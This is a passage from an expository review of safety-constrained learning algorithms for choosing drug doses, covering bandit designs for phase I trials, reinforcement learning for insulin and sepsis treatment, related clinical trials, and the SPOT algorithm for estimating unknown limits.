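In their main experiment, Shen and colleagues simulated six doses with toxicities of 1, 5, 15, 20, 45 and 60%, and set the toxicity limit at 35%. The first dose helped 10% of patients, the second 35% and the others 60%. Doses 3 and 4 are therefore the most effective doses within the limit, and dose 3 is preferable because it is less toxic.

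| Method | Trials that recommended dose 3 or 4 | Trials that recommended dose 5 or 6 | Patients who received dose 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEEDA | 95% | 4% | 17% |
| SEEDA-Plateau | 97% | 0% | 16% |
| Bandit without a toxicity limit during the trial | 94% | 3% | 45% |
| Continual reassessment | 34% | 66% | 63% |
| 3+3 rule | 30% | 68% | 23% |

SEEDA-Plateau is a version of SEEDA for targeted drugs. It assumes that the benefit rises with the dose and then levels off, and it looks for the lowest dose at which the benefit stops rising. It recommended dose 3 in 87% of trials, compared with 47% for SEEDA.

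The most informative comparison is with the bandit that has no toxicity limit, because both methods score doses by benefit in the same way. Checking toxicity reduced the share of patients who were overdosed from 45% to 17% without making the final choice less accurate.

The two standard methods look worse than they should. Continual reassessment selects the dose whose toxicity rate is closest to the target of 35%. Dose 5, at 45%, is closer than the dose at 20%, so recommending it was correct by the method's own criterion.

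The figures for the 3+3 rule are harder to explain. With these toxicities, the usual version should select dose 5 or 6 in about 13% of trials, not 68%. The simulation may have recommended the dose at which escalation stopped instead of the dose below it, which would give about 56%. A later experiment with different toxicities repeats the same numbers for the 3+3 rule.

The simulated trials were also large. The paper describes 300 groups of three patients, but its supplement gives a size of 100 for this table. Either size is several times the roughly 15 patients that the 3+3 rule typically needs.

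Shen and colleagues also ran tests based on two real datasets, but they took only the relationship between dose and benefit from the data and invented the toxicities. In one test, two doses with toxicities of 60% and 80% each went to 0.33% of patients, or one in 300. SEEDA therefore seems to have excluded both doses straight after the initial step, even though they were the most effective. With the margin from the theorems, it would have kept them much longer, so the simulations probably used a much smaller margin. If they did, the theorems don't apply to them.

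### Thompson sampling

Thompson's method relies less on exploration bonuses and more on chance. The algorithm calculates the probability that each dose is the best one, then picks a dose at random with those probabilities. For example, if dose 2 has a 20% chance of being the MTD, dose 3 has 50% and dose 4 has 30%, the next patient has a 30% chance of receiving dose 4.

Aziz and colleagues chose this method because it needs only a definition of the best dose. Other bandit algorithms look for the option with the highest average result, which in a toxicity trial would be the most harmful dose.

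They first analysed a simple version that learns about each dose separately. They proved that the number of patients it gives a wrong dose grows with the logarithm of n, and that no method that works well for all possible toxicities can do better in a large enough trial. Real trials are again too small for this result to help. If the best dose has a toxicity of 30%, the main term of the bound for a 36-patient trial allows 72 patients to receive a dose with a toxicity of 45%.

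Their more practical versions use a toxicity curve with two parameters, so results at one dose also inform the others. One of these versions excludes doses whose estimated toxicity is more than five percentage points from that of the apparent MTD. Another allows only doses already tried and the next one up. It also excludes any dose with more than an 80% probability of being more toxic than the MTD, a much looser threshold than the 25% common in escalation with overdose control.

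Aziz and colleagues simulated trials with 36 patients, six doses and a target of 30% under nine sets of toxicities. All the methods treated patients in groups of three and began by escalating from the lowest dose until the first DLT. Averaged over the nine sets, the results were:

| Method | Trials that selected the MTD | Patients who received a dose above 30% toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 3+3 rule | 33% | Not reported |
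| Continual reassessment | 56% | 29% |
| Thompson sampling, each dose separately | 26% | 39% |
| Thompson sampling with a curve | 54% | 31% |
| The same, close to the apparent MTD | 56% | 26% |
| The same, with a restricted set of doses | 54% | 17% |

The version with the best theoretical guarantee selected the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) least often, even less often than the 3+3 rule, which may use fewer patients. Random choice by itself did not make the trials safer. Restricting which doses the algorithm could choose did, and it reduced accuracy only slightly on average. The reduction was larger in some cases. When the doses had toxicity rates of 5, 12, 15, 30, 45 and 50%, the restricted version found the MTD in 44% of trials, compared with 54% for continual reassessment.

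The comparison leaves out escalation with overdose control and the interval design. Both were designed partly to avoid overdosing, so it is unclear whether restricted Thompson sampling is safer than the best standard methods.

A second set of simulations, with 60 patients per trial, tested how well restricted Thompson sampling finds the lowest dose with the greatest benefit among those within a 35% limit. One scenario matches SEEDA's main experiment, which allows a rough comparison. Restricted Thompson sampling recommended dose 3 or 4 in about 86% of trials, compared with 95% for SEEDA, and gave 8% of patients a dose above the limit, compared with 17% for SEEDA. SEEDA's trials were larger, which helps it find the right dose. The initial step alone doesn't explain SEEDA's higher overdose rate, because that step accounts for only two of its six starting doses and a small part of a large trial.

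Because it is cautious, restricted Thompson sampling can miss the best dose when that dose is close to the toxicity limit. In a scenario where the third dose has a toxicity of exactly 35%, it recommended that dose in only 14% of trials and a weaker one in 72%. An earlier method by Riviere and colleagues found the right dose in 25% of trials but recommended one that was too toxic in 36%, compared with 4% for restricted Thompson sampling.

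### Finding the best option with a known safe start

Thompson sampling is designed to treat trial participants well while learning, whereas best-arm identification optimizes only the final choice. Aziz and colleagues adapted one best-arm identification method, Sequential Halving, which in each round tests all remaining doses equally often and then drops the worse half. With 36 patients and six doses, the first round gives each dose to two patients. In the example with 50% and 70% doses, four patients would therefore be overdosed, which Aziz and colleagues call highly unethical.

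Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, add a limit on harm. Their algorithm looks for the most effective of several drugs, each at its highest safe dose. They assume investigators already know one safe dose of each drug, and the algorithm raises the dose from there.

In the simplest version, harm is proportional to the dose. Suppose 10 mg produces harm of 0.10, give or take 0.02. In the worst case, each milligram adds 0.012, so with a limit of 0.30 the algorithm can safely raise the dose to 25 mg. Results at 25 mg then narrow the uncertainty, so the algorithm can raise it further. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm never exceeds the limit and identifies the best drug.

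Real toxicity is rarely proportional to dose. A more general version assumes only that harm rises with the dose and that investigators know the steepest possible rise. If harm at the current dose is well below the limit, the dose can be raised slightly without exceeding the limit, even at the steepest rise. This version lets the algorithm exceed the limit by a small margin, set in advance, so that it can test slightly above a drug's highest safe dose. These tests give an upper bound on the drug's benefit at that safe dose, which the algorithm needs to rule the drug out.

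The main obstacle is again the number of patients required. With five drugs, yes-or-no outcomes and a 5% chance of error, the formula for the proportional version gives about 5,000 patients per drug to measure harm to within three percentage points. Wang and colleagues report that their algorithms found the best option in every simulation without using an unsafe dose. But in the drug simulation, the best drug helped about half of patients and the others helped almost none, so the best drug was unusually easy to identify.

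### Patients who react differently

A dose that is safe for the average participant may be too toxic for some groups. Suppose a dose causes DLTs in 20% of men and 45% of women. If four in five participants are men, the overall rate is 25%, so a trial with a 30% limit would accept the dose even though the rate among women is well above that limit. Chien and colleagues cite research showing that women have a much higher risk of adverse drug effects than men.

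Their algorithm, SAFE-T, estimates separate toxicity and benefit curves for each group. It uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that assumes nearby doses have similar effects without fixing the shape of the curve. The curves for different groups are linked, so results in men also inform the estimates for women, but less strongly than results in other women. A trial proceeds as follows:

1. The first participants receive the lowest dose, which investigators presume to be safe.
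2. For each later participant, the algorithm considers the doses that this person's group has already tried and the next one up.
3. It keeps only the doses whose estimated toxicity is within the limit even after adding an allowance for uncertainty.
4. In an exploration phase, it gives the highest of these doses if the group hasn't tried it yet, and otherwise the one with the most uncertain toxicity.
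5. In a later phase, it chooses doses mainly for their benefit.
6. At the end, it recommends a dose for each group by weighing benefit against toxicity.

Unlike SEEDA's margin, the allowance in the third step makes it harder for a dose to qualify. If the statistical model is right, all doses after the initial phase are safe with probability at least 1 − δ. This protects individual participants, because a low dose for one person cannot offset an overdose for another.

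The protection requires strong evidence that each dose is safe because the algorithm divides δ among all the remaining participants. With a δ of 5% and 50 participants remaining, each dose may have only a 0.1% chance of exceeding the limit, which requires an allowance of about three standard deviations. Without a model, it would take 20 patients in a row without a DLT to show that a dose meets this standard for a 30% limit. Four would be enough at the 25% chance that overdose control commonly accepts. SAFE-T can require fewer than 20 because it makes assumptions about the curve before the trial, so its guarantee depends on those assumptions.

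Chien and colleagues acknowledge that theoretical guarantees may depend on untestable assumptions, including that the lowest dose is safe. They therefore add a practical rule that gives participants the lowest dose if no dose passes the check and stops the trial once this has happened a set number of times. They report that SAFE-T generally outperformed comparable methods in simulations with different trial sizes and mixtures of groups.

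When doses are escalated separately for each group, a small group also reaches higher doses slowly. If 60 people take part and one in five is a woman, only 12 participants provide direct evidence about women. Dividing them further by age or ethnicity would leave almost nobody in some groups, a problem that Chien and colleagues recognise.

### Training a neural network on simulated trials

The algorithms so far learn mostly from the trial's own patients. In deep reinforcement learning, most of the learning happens in simulation, where a neural network can train on a very large number of trials without overdosing any patients. Matsuura, Sakamaki and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Optimal Dose Escalation Methods Using Deep Reinforcement Learning in Phase I Oncology Trials*. Their network learns when to raise or lower the dose and when to stop, so as to find the MTD as often as possible.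 In their simulations, it found the MTD more often than the 3+3 rule, continual reassessment and the interval design did.

After training, investigators can freeze the policy and test it on more simulated trials before treating anyone. They can measure how often it overdoses simulated patients and reject it if the rate is too high. But the simulations rely on invented toxicity curves, and a policy trained only on gradual increases may respond badly to a drug whose toxicity jumps between two doses. Rewarding the policy for finding the MTD also doesn't limit overdoses during the trial, so the designers need to add a penalty for them or a separate safety rule.

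### Use in real trials and statisticians' objections

The developers of SEEDA and SAFE-T tested their methods in simulations, as did Aziz and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. Villar, Bowden and Wason wrote in *Multi-Armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) that little of bandit theory had been used in trials. Villar later helped develop SEEDA, and the 2020 SEEDA paper still referred to a "lack of adoption in actual clinical trials".

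I-SPY 2, a phase II breast cancer trial that began in 2010, used a related method to assign patients more often to drugs that seemed to work for their type of tumour. It compared drugs at doses that earlier trials had already examined, so it provides little evidence about whether an algorithm can safely search for an unknown toxicity limit.

Some of the reluctance has statistical reasons. Shen and colleagues list a lack of randomisation, reduced statistical power and problems with estimation among the weaknesses of earlier bandit designs. Estimates are less reliable because the algorithm chooses which doses to test. If a good dose happens to fail in its first two patients, the algorithm may rarely try it again, and its recorded success rate stays too low. Without randomisation, changes over time can also distort the results. If healthier patients join later, the doses they receive will look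 safer than they are.

Defenders of these designs can reply that the 3+3 rule and continual reassessment also assign doses according to earlier results, and that a first trial has to choose a dose for further study rather than measure its effect precisely. Thompson sampling also restores some randomisation. These replies are weaker for benefit than for toxicity. If one dose helps 40% of patients and another helps 60%, and ten patients receive each, there is about a 24% chance that the worse dose looks at least as good as the better one. An algorithm that favours apparent benefit will therefore often respond to chance differences.

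Researchers also disagree about whom the trial should serve. Chien and colleagues point out that participants often believe a trial's main purpose is to improve their own health, although standard designs put scientific results first. An algorithm that maximises benefit during the trial brings the design closer to what participants expect. But Aziz and colleagues note that in standard bandit problems, a method with less regret is more likely to choose the wrong option at the end. The trial may then give a few dozen participants better treatment but recommend a worse dose for thousands of later patients.

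## Learned dosing during continuing treatment

Researchers run dose-finding trials to find a dose that most patients can tolerate. After regulators approve the drug, doctors still have to adjust the dose for each patient, sometimes every few hours. They do this with insulin in diabetes and with anaesthetics during surgery. In sepsis, an infection that causes organ failure, they adjust intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels.

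Continuing treatment is a Markov decision process rather than a bandit, and harm is also measured differently. Phase I investigators count severe side effects over weeks, whereas a doctor adjusting insulin measures blood glucose, tries to keep it within limits, and can see the result within hours. Too little of a drug can be as dangerous as too much. A phase I participant on a weak dose misses a possible benefit, but a sepsis patient with very low blood pressure may die without a vasopressor.

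Researchers can't let an algorithm try out doses on critically ill patients, so they train it on offline data, the records of past doses and outcomes. Many such records exist for approved drugs. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used records from nearly 13,000 hospital patients, far more than a phase I trial enrols. But hospital records often don't show why clinicians chose the doses they gave.

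### Ranges, dose caps and rare doses

The usual target range for blood glucose is 70 to 180 mg/dL. Below it, patients can become confused or lose consciousness, and long periods above it damage blood vessels and nerves. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) takes the range from an international consensus that diabetes specialists published in 2019. Under the consensus, most patients should spend more than 70% of the time within the range and less than 4% below it. For older and frail patients, who are in more danger from low glucose, 50% within the range is enough, but no more than 1% should be below it. For pregnant women with type 1 diabetes, the range is lower, at 63 to 140 mg/dL. Anaesthetists also use a target range for the depth of anaesthesia, commonly 40 to 60 on an index that a monitor calculates from brain waves.

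These figures would fit a constrained Markov decision process directly. The harm signal would be one for every reading below 70, and the limit would be 4% of readings. Wang and colleagues put the range into the reward instead. A glucose reading scores 1 at about 112 mg/dL, and the score falls to 0 at both 70 and 180. Any reading below 70 or above about 220 scores −1. (These values use the standard form of the formula. With the brackets as the paper prints them, every reading would score −1.)

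The reward therefore penalizes a glucose reading of 40, which can cause a seizure, no more than a reading of 69 or 220. The scores also add up over time, so a perfect reading can offset a dangerous one, just as cautious episodes offset breaches in the weak measure of violation. The reward does not limit how often glucose may fall below 70.

Many glucose readings can also be too low when the average is within the target range. In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) trained a neural network to choose insulin doses and reported an average glucose of 80 mg/dL. If single readings had a standard deviation of 25 mg/dL, about a third would be below 70 mg/dL.

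Insulin also keeps working for hours. A patient at 150 mg/dL who has just injected far too much is still within the range, but will need sugar to prevent the coming fall because no later insulin dose can prevent it. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, call a state unrecoverable if no sequence of later actions can prevent a violation. A constraint on glucose alone misses such states, so the software also has to predict the effect of insulin already in the body.

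A cap on the dose is simpler, because the software can check it before anyone gives the drug. Kushwaha and colleagues write it as doseₜ ≤ d_max at every step. Wang and colleagues let their system choose a number from 1 to 40, presumably units of insulin, and don't explain why the limit is 40. That limit offers little protection to a typical patient, since half of the patients in Ying and colleagues' trial needed no more than about 30 units in a whole day.

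A cap on the change in dose can follow the patient more closely. Wang and colleagues compared their system with standard rules from clinical guidelines and consensus formulas. One rule changes the long-acting dose by between −2 and +6 units, depending on glucose before breakfast. Adding six units is a 60% increase for someone on 10 units but only 10% for someone on 60. Another rule changes the dose by 20% a day, which scales with the patient's needs but may be too slow for someone who starts on far too little.

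Developers can also forbid doses that clinicians rarely gave. An algorithm may overrate such a dose because a few patients who received it happened to do well, and it can't correct the error by trying the dose again. Brahmanage and Kumar's method avoids this error by never estimating the value of actions outside the data. They tested it on standard benchmarks and on ship navigation in the Singapore Strait, but not on dosing.

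A dosing version needs a cut-off, such as at least five earlier patients in a similar condition who received the dose. The developer chooses this number, which has no medical meaning, since the same dose could fail the test in a small hospital's records and pass it in a large one's. Patients with unusual conditions would also have fewer permitted doses, because few records resemble theirs. Wang and colleagues use a softer version without a cut-off, in which training penalises the policy for departing from the clinician's dose.

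### The AI Clinician and offline evaluation

Sepsis shows what can happen when a dosing system has no separate constraint. Doctors have traditionally tried to keep mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat, above 65 mmHg, but *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that a single target does not suit every patient. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes its design:

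1. The researchers took the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients with sepsis from hospitals in Boston and split them into four-hour blocks.
2. The software assigned the patient's condition in each block to one of 750 states.
3. For each state, it learned which doses of fluid and vasopressor to recommend.

The system received a reward only at the end, positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and negative otherwise. It was therefore penalized for a dangerous dose only if the patients who received that dose died more often.

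Komorowski and colleagues estimated from the records that the system's policy was better than the clinicians'. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the system's recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues warned in their 2019 guidelines for reinforcement learning in health care that such evaluations can mislead. The records may lack information that influenced the clinicians, and the result may depend on very few patients.

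The second problem comes from the way offline evaluation works. A common method, importance sampling, gives each patient's record a weight:

weight = product over all steps of (chance that the new policy gives the recorded dose ÷ chance that clinicians give it)

The estimated value of the new policy is the average of weight × total reward across patients. Suppose the policy recommends one dose in each state, and clinicians chose that dose 80% of the time. A three-day record has 18 four-hour blocks, so clinicians and the policy would agree in every block in 0.8¹⁸, or 1.8%, of records. About 308 of the 17,083 patients would match, and the rest would have a weight of zero. If clinicians chose the recommended dose only half the time, the expected number of matching patients would be less than one.

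Patients whose doses match the policy's recommendations are also unlikely to be typical. Doctors depart from common doses when a case is complicated, so a policy that recommends common doses will match the simpler cases, in which more patients survive anyway. The same caution applies to insulin dosing, where Wang and colleagues found that glucose control was best in patients whose doses had been close to their system's recommendations. Those patients may have been easier to treat.

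### Retraining the AI Clinician against named hazards

Some of the AI Clinician's developers later gave it an explicit harm signal. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues defined four hazardous decisions from the medical literature and several rounds of discussion with clinicians. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid the patient has.

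| Hazardous decision | Condition in which it counts | How often clinicians did it in that condition |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | Arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | 53.7% |
| Highest vasopressor dose (above 0.65 µg per kg per minute) | Arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Arterial pressure at most 55 and venous pressure at most 5 mmHg | 53.8% |
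| Highest fluid dose (above 240 mL per hour) | Arterial pressure at least 75 and venous pressure at least 15 mmHg, with more than 10 litres of surplus fluid | 37.4% |

Medicine has no agreed cut-offs for high and low blood pressure, so Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison with a range of thresholds. The original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous decisions than clinicians did for three of the four hazards. The difference in the third row of the table could be due to chance, because its condition occurred only 661 times.

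They then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision in the records, a figure they found by trial and error. Over all 984,269 data points, the results were:

| Source of the doses | Hazardous decisions | Share of data points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% |

Retraining removed only about 6% of the original system's hazardous decisions. One likely reason is that the system recommends the same doses to everyone in a state, and a state can include patients with different blood pressures. A shield could have removed nearly all the hazardous decisions, because each hazard is a precise combination of condition and dose that software can check for before recommending a dose. However, some patients need an exception to a complete ban. Festor and colleagues mention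 people with bleeding around the brain, whose doctors may raise their blood pressure on purpose.

The clinicians' own figures also give reason to doubt the definitions. In more than half of the cases with very low arterial pressure, clinicians gave little or no treatment. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to be less severely ill, and suggest that doctors may have tolerated the low pressure for that reason. Some patients were probably at the end of life, although the researchers had tried to exclude those whose active treatment had stopped. The retrained system recommends low doses of vasopressors more often, which helps patients whom doctors had neglected but overtreats those they had good reason to leave alone.

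No patient received the recommended doses, so the counts in the table are of what the system would have advised for patients whose condition resulted from the clinicians' treatment. If the system had treated them from the start, they might have reached dangerous blood pressures more often or less often.

Festor and colleagues also estimated the value of each policy offline. The original policy scored 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the clinicians' 0. The researchers point out that the penalties alone would lower the retrained policy's score. The original's score is harder to explain. The 2018 system gave 100 points for survival and deducted 100 for death. If the scale was still the same, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived. Better dosing of two treatments is very unlikely to achieve that, since more than 40% of patients with septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, die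 in hospital.

### When the records omit the reason for a dose

A policy can satisfy a constraint on offline data but violate it when used to treat patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* describes how software with incomplete information about a patient's fluid balance might recommend more fluid when the clinician can see that the patient already has too much.

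Suppose 1,000 patients have the same recorded blood pressure and laboratory values, so the software treats them as identical. Of these patients, 300 are visibly swollen with fluid, but their records don't mention it. A large dose of fluid causes fluid in the lungs in 5% of the patients without swelling and 60% of those with it. The constraint allows this complication in at most 10% of the patients who receive the large dose.

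| | Not swollen | Swollen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Received the large dose from clinicians | 600 | 20 | 620 |
| Had fluid in the lungs as a result | 30 | 12 | 42 (6.8%) |
| Would have it if everyone received the large dose | 35 | 180 | 215 (21.5%) |

The complication rate in the records is 6.8%, so a policy that gives everyone the large dose appears to meet the limit, but its actual rate would be 21.5%. The recorded rate is lower because clinicians noticed the swelling and gave less fluid to most of the patients who had it.

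A million such records would give the same 6.8% more precisely. Importance sampling would also give 6.8%, because it corrects for how often clinicians chose the large dose in the recorded state, not for the swelling. A ban on rare doses would not exclude the large dose, which 62% of the patients received.

The records show 42 complications among the patients who received the large dose, but not how the other 380 patients would have reacted to it. If none of the 380 would have had fluid in the lungs, the rate for everyone would be 4.2%, and if all of them would have, it would be 42.2%. The 10% limit is inside this range, so without further assumptions the data can't show whether the policy meets it.

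The direct remedy is to record the missing sign, but someone must first know what is missing. Doctors could also review each recommendation. To keep the complication rate at 10%, they would have to reject the large dose for at least 230 of the 300 patients with swelling. They might do so if they examined every patient, but probably not if they had come to trust the software.

Unrecorded factors also affect insulin dosing. A nurse may know that a patient has skipped dinner and needs less insulin. Wang and colleagues trained their system on hospital patients who all received standard meals, and acknowledge that outside hospital it would have to account for differences in diet and exercise.

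### Trials with patients

Wang and colleagues then tested their system in 2022 on 16 patients with type 2 diabetes in a Shanghai hospital. It recommended insulin doses for up to five days, and the treating doctor could reject any recommendation. Average glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL between the first and last day.

The trial had no comparison group, and patients admitted for poorly controlled diabetes usually improve with regular meals and daily dose adjustments. When the researchers calculated how many participants they needed, they assumed that adjustment by clinicians lowers glucose by about 45 mg/dL. They observed the same improvement with the algorithm, so the trial shows that the system is usable but not that it is better than a clinician.

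Ying and colleagues ran a randomised trial at three Chinese hospitals, comparing doses recommended by software, subject to a doctor's approval, with doses chosen by senior endocrinologists. The two studies share several authors and a hospital, but Ying and colleagues do not describe their software as reinforcement learning and cite a different paper for its development.

| | Wang and colleagues | Ying and colleagues: software | Ying and colleagues: endocrinologists |
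|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 16 | 75 | 74 |
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL | 61.4% on the first day, 85.5% on the last | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Time at low glucose | 1.2% on the first day, 1.3% on the last (below 70) | 3.3% (54–70) | 3.1% (54–70) |
| Severe low-glucose events | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommendations that doctors followed | 90.2% | 98.9% | – |

Ying and colleagues decided in advance to count the software as no worse than the endocrinologists if the results ruled out a loss of more than six percentage points of time in range. Patients' time in range was 2.7 points higher with its use (confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0), so the software met this criterion.

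They set no such margin for low glucose. The trial did not rule out that the software added up to 1.8 percentage points, or 26 minutes a day, to the time patients spent between 54 and 70 mg/dL. A constrained formulation would reverse the priorities by setting a firm limit on low glucose and then comparing time in range. The absence of severe events is also limited evidence of safety, because the true rate could still be almost 4% with none in 75 patients, and 17% with none in 16.

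Both trials tested the software together with the doctors who supervised it. Doctors rejected about one recommendation in ten in the first trial and 8 of 760 in the second. A low rejection rate may mean the advice was good or that doctors stopped checking it carefully. How safe the software would be without supervision also depends on whether the rejected doses were dangerous or merely unusual.

Evidence from outside hospital comes mostly from software that doesn't use reinforcement learning. University of Virginia's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) reports a 16-week trial with 30 participants. Time in range rose from 54.1% to 75.3% among those who received weekly dose recommendations from an algorithm, and from 50.2% to 55.3% among those who monitored their own glucose. The algorithm group also used a continuous glucose sensor, which may explain part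 of the difference. The university does not describe the algorithm as reinforcement learning.

Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, found seven randomised trials published between 2020 and 2025, including Ying and colleagues'. The paper describes none of the systems as reinforcement learning. None of the trials found an increase in severe low-glucose events, but most were small and short.

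One of the seven studies tested PEPPER, an adviser for mealtime insulin in type 1 diabetes. Its safety limits restricted about 5% of the doses it recommended, and patients accepted 87% of its recommendations. Their glucose was in the target range 62.5% of the time, compared with 58.4% for patients using an ordinary dose calculator, a difference that could be due to chance. Another adaptive adviser did not improve glucose control, and patients accepted 78.7% of its mealtime doses, compared with 93.5% for a calculator that did not adapt.

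The largest benefit came from a voice assistant that applied fixed rules clinicians had approved. After eight weeks, 81.3% of its users had their glucose under control, compared with 25.0% of patients receiving standard care. The assistant changed doses 7.3 times on average, compared with 1.6 times under standard care. Frequent adjustment may therefore matter more than a learned policy, and fixed rules are much easier to check for safety.

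At least one randomised trial has set out to test reinforcement learning itself. Clinical Trials Finder's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* describes a study of 16 adults that compares an existing automated insulin system with and without a mealtime-dosing module trained by reinforcement learning. The study began in February 2025 and was planned to end in July, according to Tundra Space's page of the same title.

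Learned dosing is less advanced for sepsis than for diabetes. According to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, most of the evidence on using AI to adjust fluids is still retrospective, and decision support is acceptable at this stage but unsupervised use is not. Trials are also harder to run in sepsis. A glucose sensor shows within hours whether an insulin dose was right, but when a sepsis patient dies weeks after treatment, it is rarely clear whether a particular dose of fluid contributed.

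## Estimating an unknown limit while acting

A learned policy for driving or dosing usually has a safety limit set in advance, such as 10 seconds per trip spent too close to other cars, or 4% of glucose readings below 70 mg/dL. Zuo and He's algorithm, SPOT (Stochastic Pessimistic-Optimistic Thresholding), instead estimates the limit from noisy readings while the system acts.

Zuo and He write the constraint the other way round. Their signal g is between zero and one at each step and counts something good, such as keeping a safe distance. Its expected total has to reach a threshold α. If harm at each step is 1 − g, then for an episode of H steps:

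expected total of g ≥ α means the same as expected total harm ≤ H − α

For example, keeping a safe distance in at least 90 steps of a 100-step trip means being too close in at most 10. The limit on harm is d = H − α, so a higher threshold α means a lower limit.

### How SPOT works

Each action returns a reward, a harm value and a reading of the limit. SPOT keeps separate estimates for each combination of state, action and step. An episode proceeds as follows:

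1. SPOT averages the recent readings of the limit. The window is a fixed share of all episodes so far. With a share of one half, episode 100 uses the last 50 episodes and episode 1,000 uses the last 500.
2. It calculates a margin of error, which shrinks as readings accumulate. The strict version subtracts this margin from the estimated limit, and the lenient version adds it.
3. It estimates the policy's reward and harm from all past data, giving rarely tried actions the benefit of the doubt on both.
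4. It makes actions more likely if they combine high reward with low weighted harm.
5. It adjusts the weight on harm with the Lagrangian update, using the estimated limit in place of a known one.
6. It runs the policy for one episode and collects new readings.

Suppose the estimated limit is 10 seconds per trip, the margin of error is 3 seconds and the policy's estimated harm is 9 seconds. The weight on harm rises under the strict limit of 7 seconds, which the policy exceeds, and falls under the lenient limit of 13 seconds, which it doesn't. Zuo and He also suggest blending the two for users who want an intermediate approach.

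The strict version is conservative only in estimating the limit. Step 3 still underestimates the harm of actions the system has rarely tried, and this underestimate shrinks at the same rate as the margin of error, so the two corrections can cancel out for an unfamiliar manoeuvre. SEEDA's optimistic margin for toxicity has a similar effect.

SPOT also needs a cap on the weight. Zuo and He calculate this cap as the extra reward that the best policy earns over some safe policy, divided by the distance between that safe policy's harm and the limit. Running SPOT therefore requires a rough idea of that distance, even though SPOT is supposed to discover the limit.

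### What Zuo and He prove

Regret and constraint violation both grow with the square root of the number of episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Earlier algorithms achieve the same rate when the limit is known, so not knowing it makes little difference in the long run. Zuo and He prove this but report no experiments.

The bound covers only the weak form of violation, in which careful episodes offset dangerous ones. Zuo and He also conclude that strict estimates reduce violation while lenient ones reduce regret. Their bounds support the claim about regret. The violation bounds for strict and lenient estimates both contain a term for the error in estimating the limit, and with a single constraint this term is the same size in each. The theorems don't show that strict estimates reduce violation, although strict estimates may still be safer in practice.

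The proof for the strict version also assumes that some policy keeps harm below the strict limit with room to spare. In the first episode, the margin of error is as large as the greatest possible harm in an episode, so the strict limit is zero. No policy can cause less than zero harm, so the assumption fails at the start of learning.

The accuracy proof for SPOT also doesn't cover limits that change over time. Zuo and He motivate the method with changing conditions, and its moving window is meant to drop old readings, but the proof assumes that the average limit is fixed. Suppose a car has made 500 trips under a speed limit of 100 km/h when it crosses a border and the limit drops to 80. If the window covers the most recent half of its trips, the estimate is still about 93 km/h after another 100 trips and reaches 80 only after 500. A car that had made 5,000 trips before the change would need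 another 5,000. Engineers could avoid this delay by including the country in the state, so that crossing a border starts a new estimate, but the car would then arrive with no readings.

### Who supplies readings of the limit

SPOT depends on readings whose errors average out, but even a camera that reads speed signs may make errors that don't. If the camera misreads a 60 km/h sign as 80 one time in ten, its readings will average 62 km/h over many signs, although the most common reading, 60, is correct.

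A driver who gets a speeding ticket at 70 km/h learns that the limit is below 70, but not what it is. Drivers learn very little from not getting a ticket, because the police don't check every car.

Averaging also causes trouble when the limit varies. Suppose a car needs a gap of 30 metres on dry days and 70 metres on wet ones, and half the days are wet. The average is 50 metres, which is too short on every wet day. SPOT's theorems compare the policy with the average limit, so a constant gap of 50 metres would count as safe unless the state recorded the weather.

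In SPOT, the agent gets a reading of the limit only after it acts. Estimating a limit this way makes sense mainly when acting is the only way to get a reading. Speed limits are a poor example, because a human driver sees the sign before choosing a speed, and a car can get most limits from a map before it sets off. Road grip is a better one, because a car can measure it only where it drives. However, grip changes with the weather, so an average of the readings can be misleading.

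Dose trials give no readings of the limit, since patients' reactions measure only toxicity. Investigators could ask patients or doctors what toxicity rate they would accept and treat each answer as a reading, but they could ask everyone before giving the first dose.

### Thirty patients and six doses

Suppose that each patient in a dose trial somehow did supply a reading of the acceptable toxicity rate. SPOT's formula for the margin of error is:

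margin = min{H, √(4H² ln(mSAHT/δ) ÷ N)}

Here, m is the number of constraints, S the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps, T the number of episodes and δ the permitted chance of error. N is the number of recent readings for the action in question. In a trial with one constraint, one state, one decision per patient, six doses, 30 patients and a 5% chance of error, the logarithm is ln(6 × 30 ÷ 0.05), or about 8.2. The formula becomes:

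margin = min{1, √(32.8 ÷ N)}

Even if all 30 patients receive the same dose, the square root is 1.05, so the margin stays at its maximum of 100 percentage points. With an estimated limit of 30%, the formula would give the trial no information, because the strict limit would be −70%, which excludes every dose, and the lenient limit would be 130%, which permits every dose.

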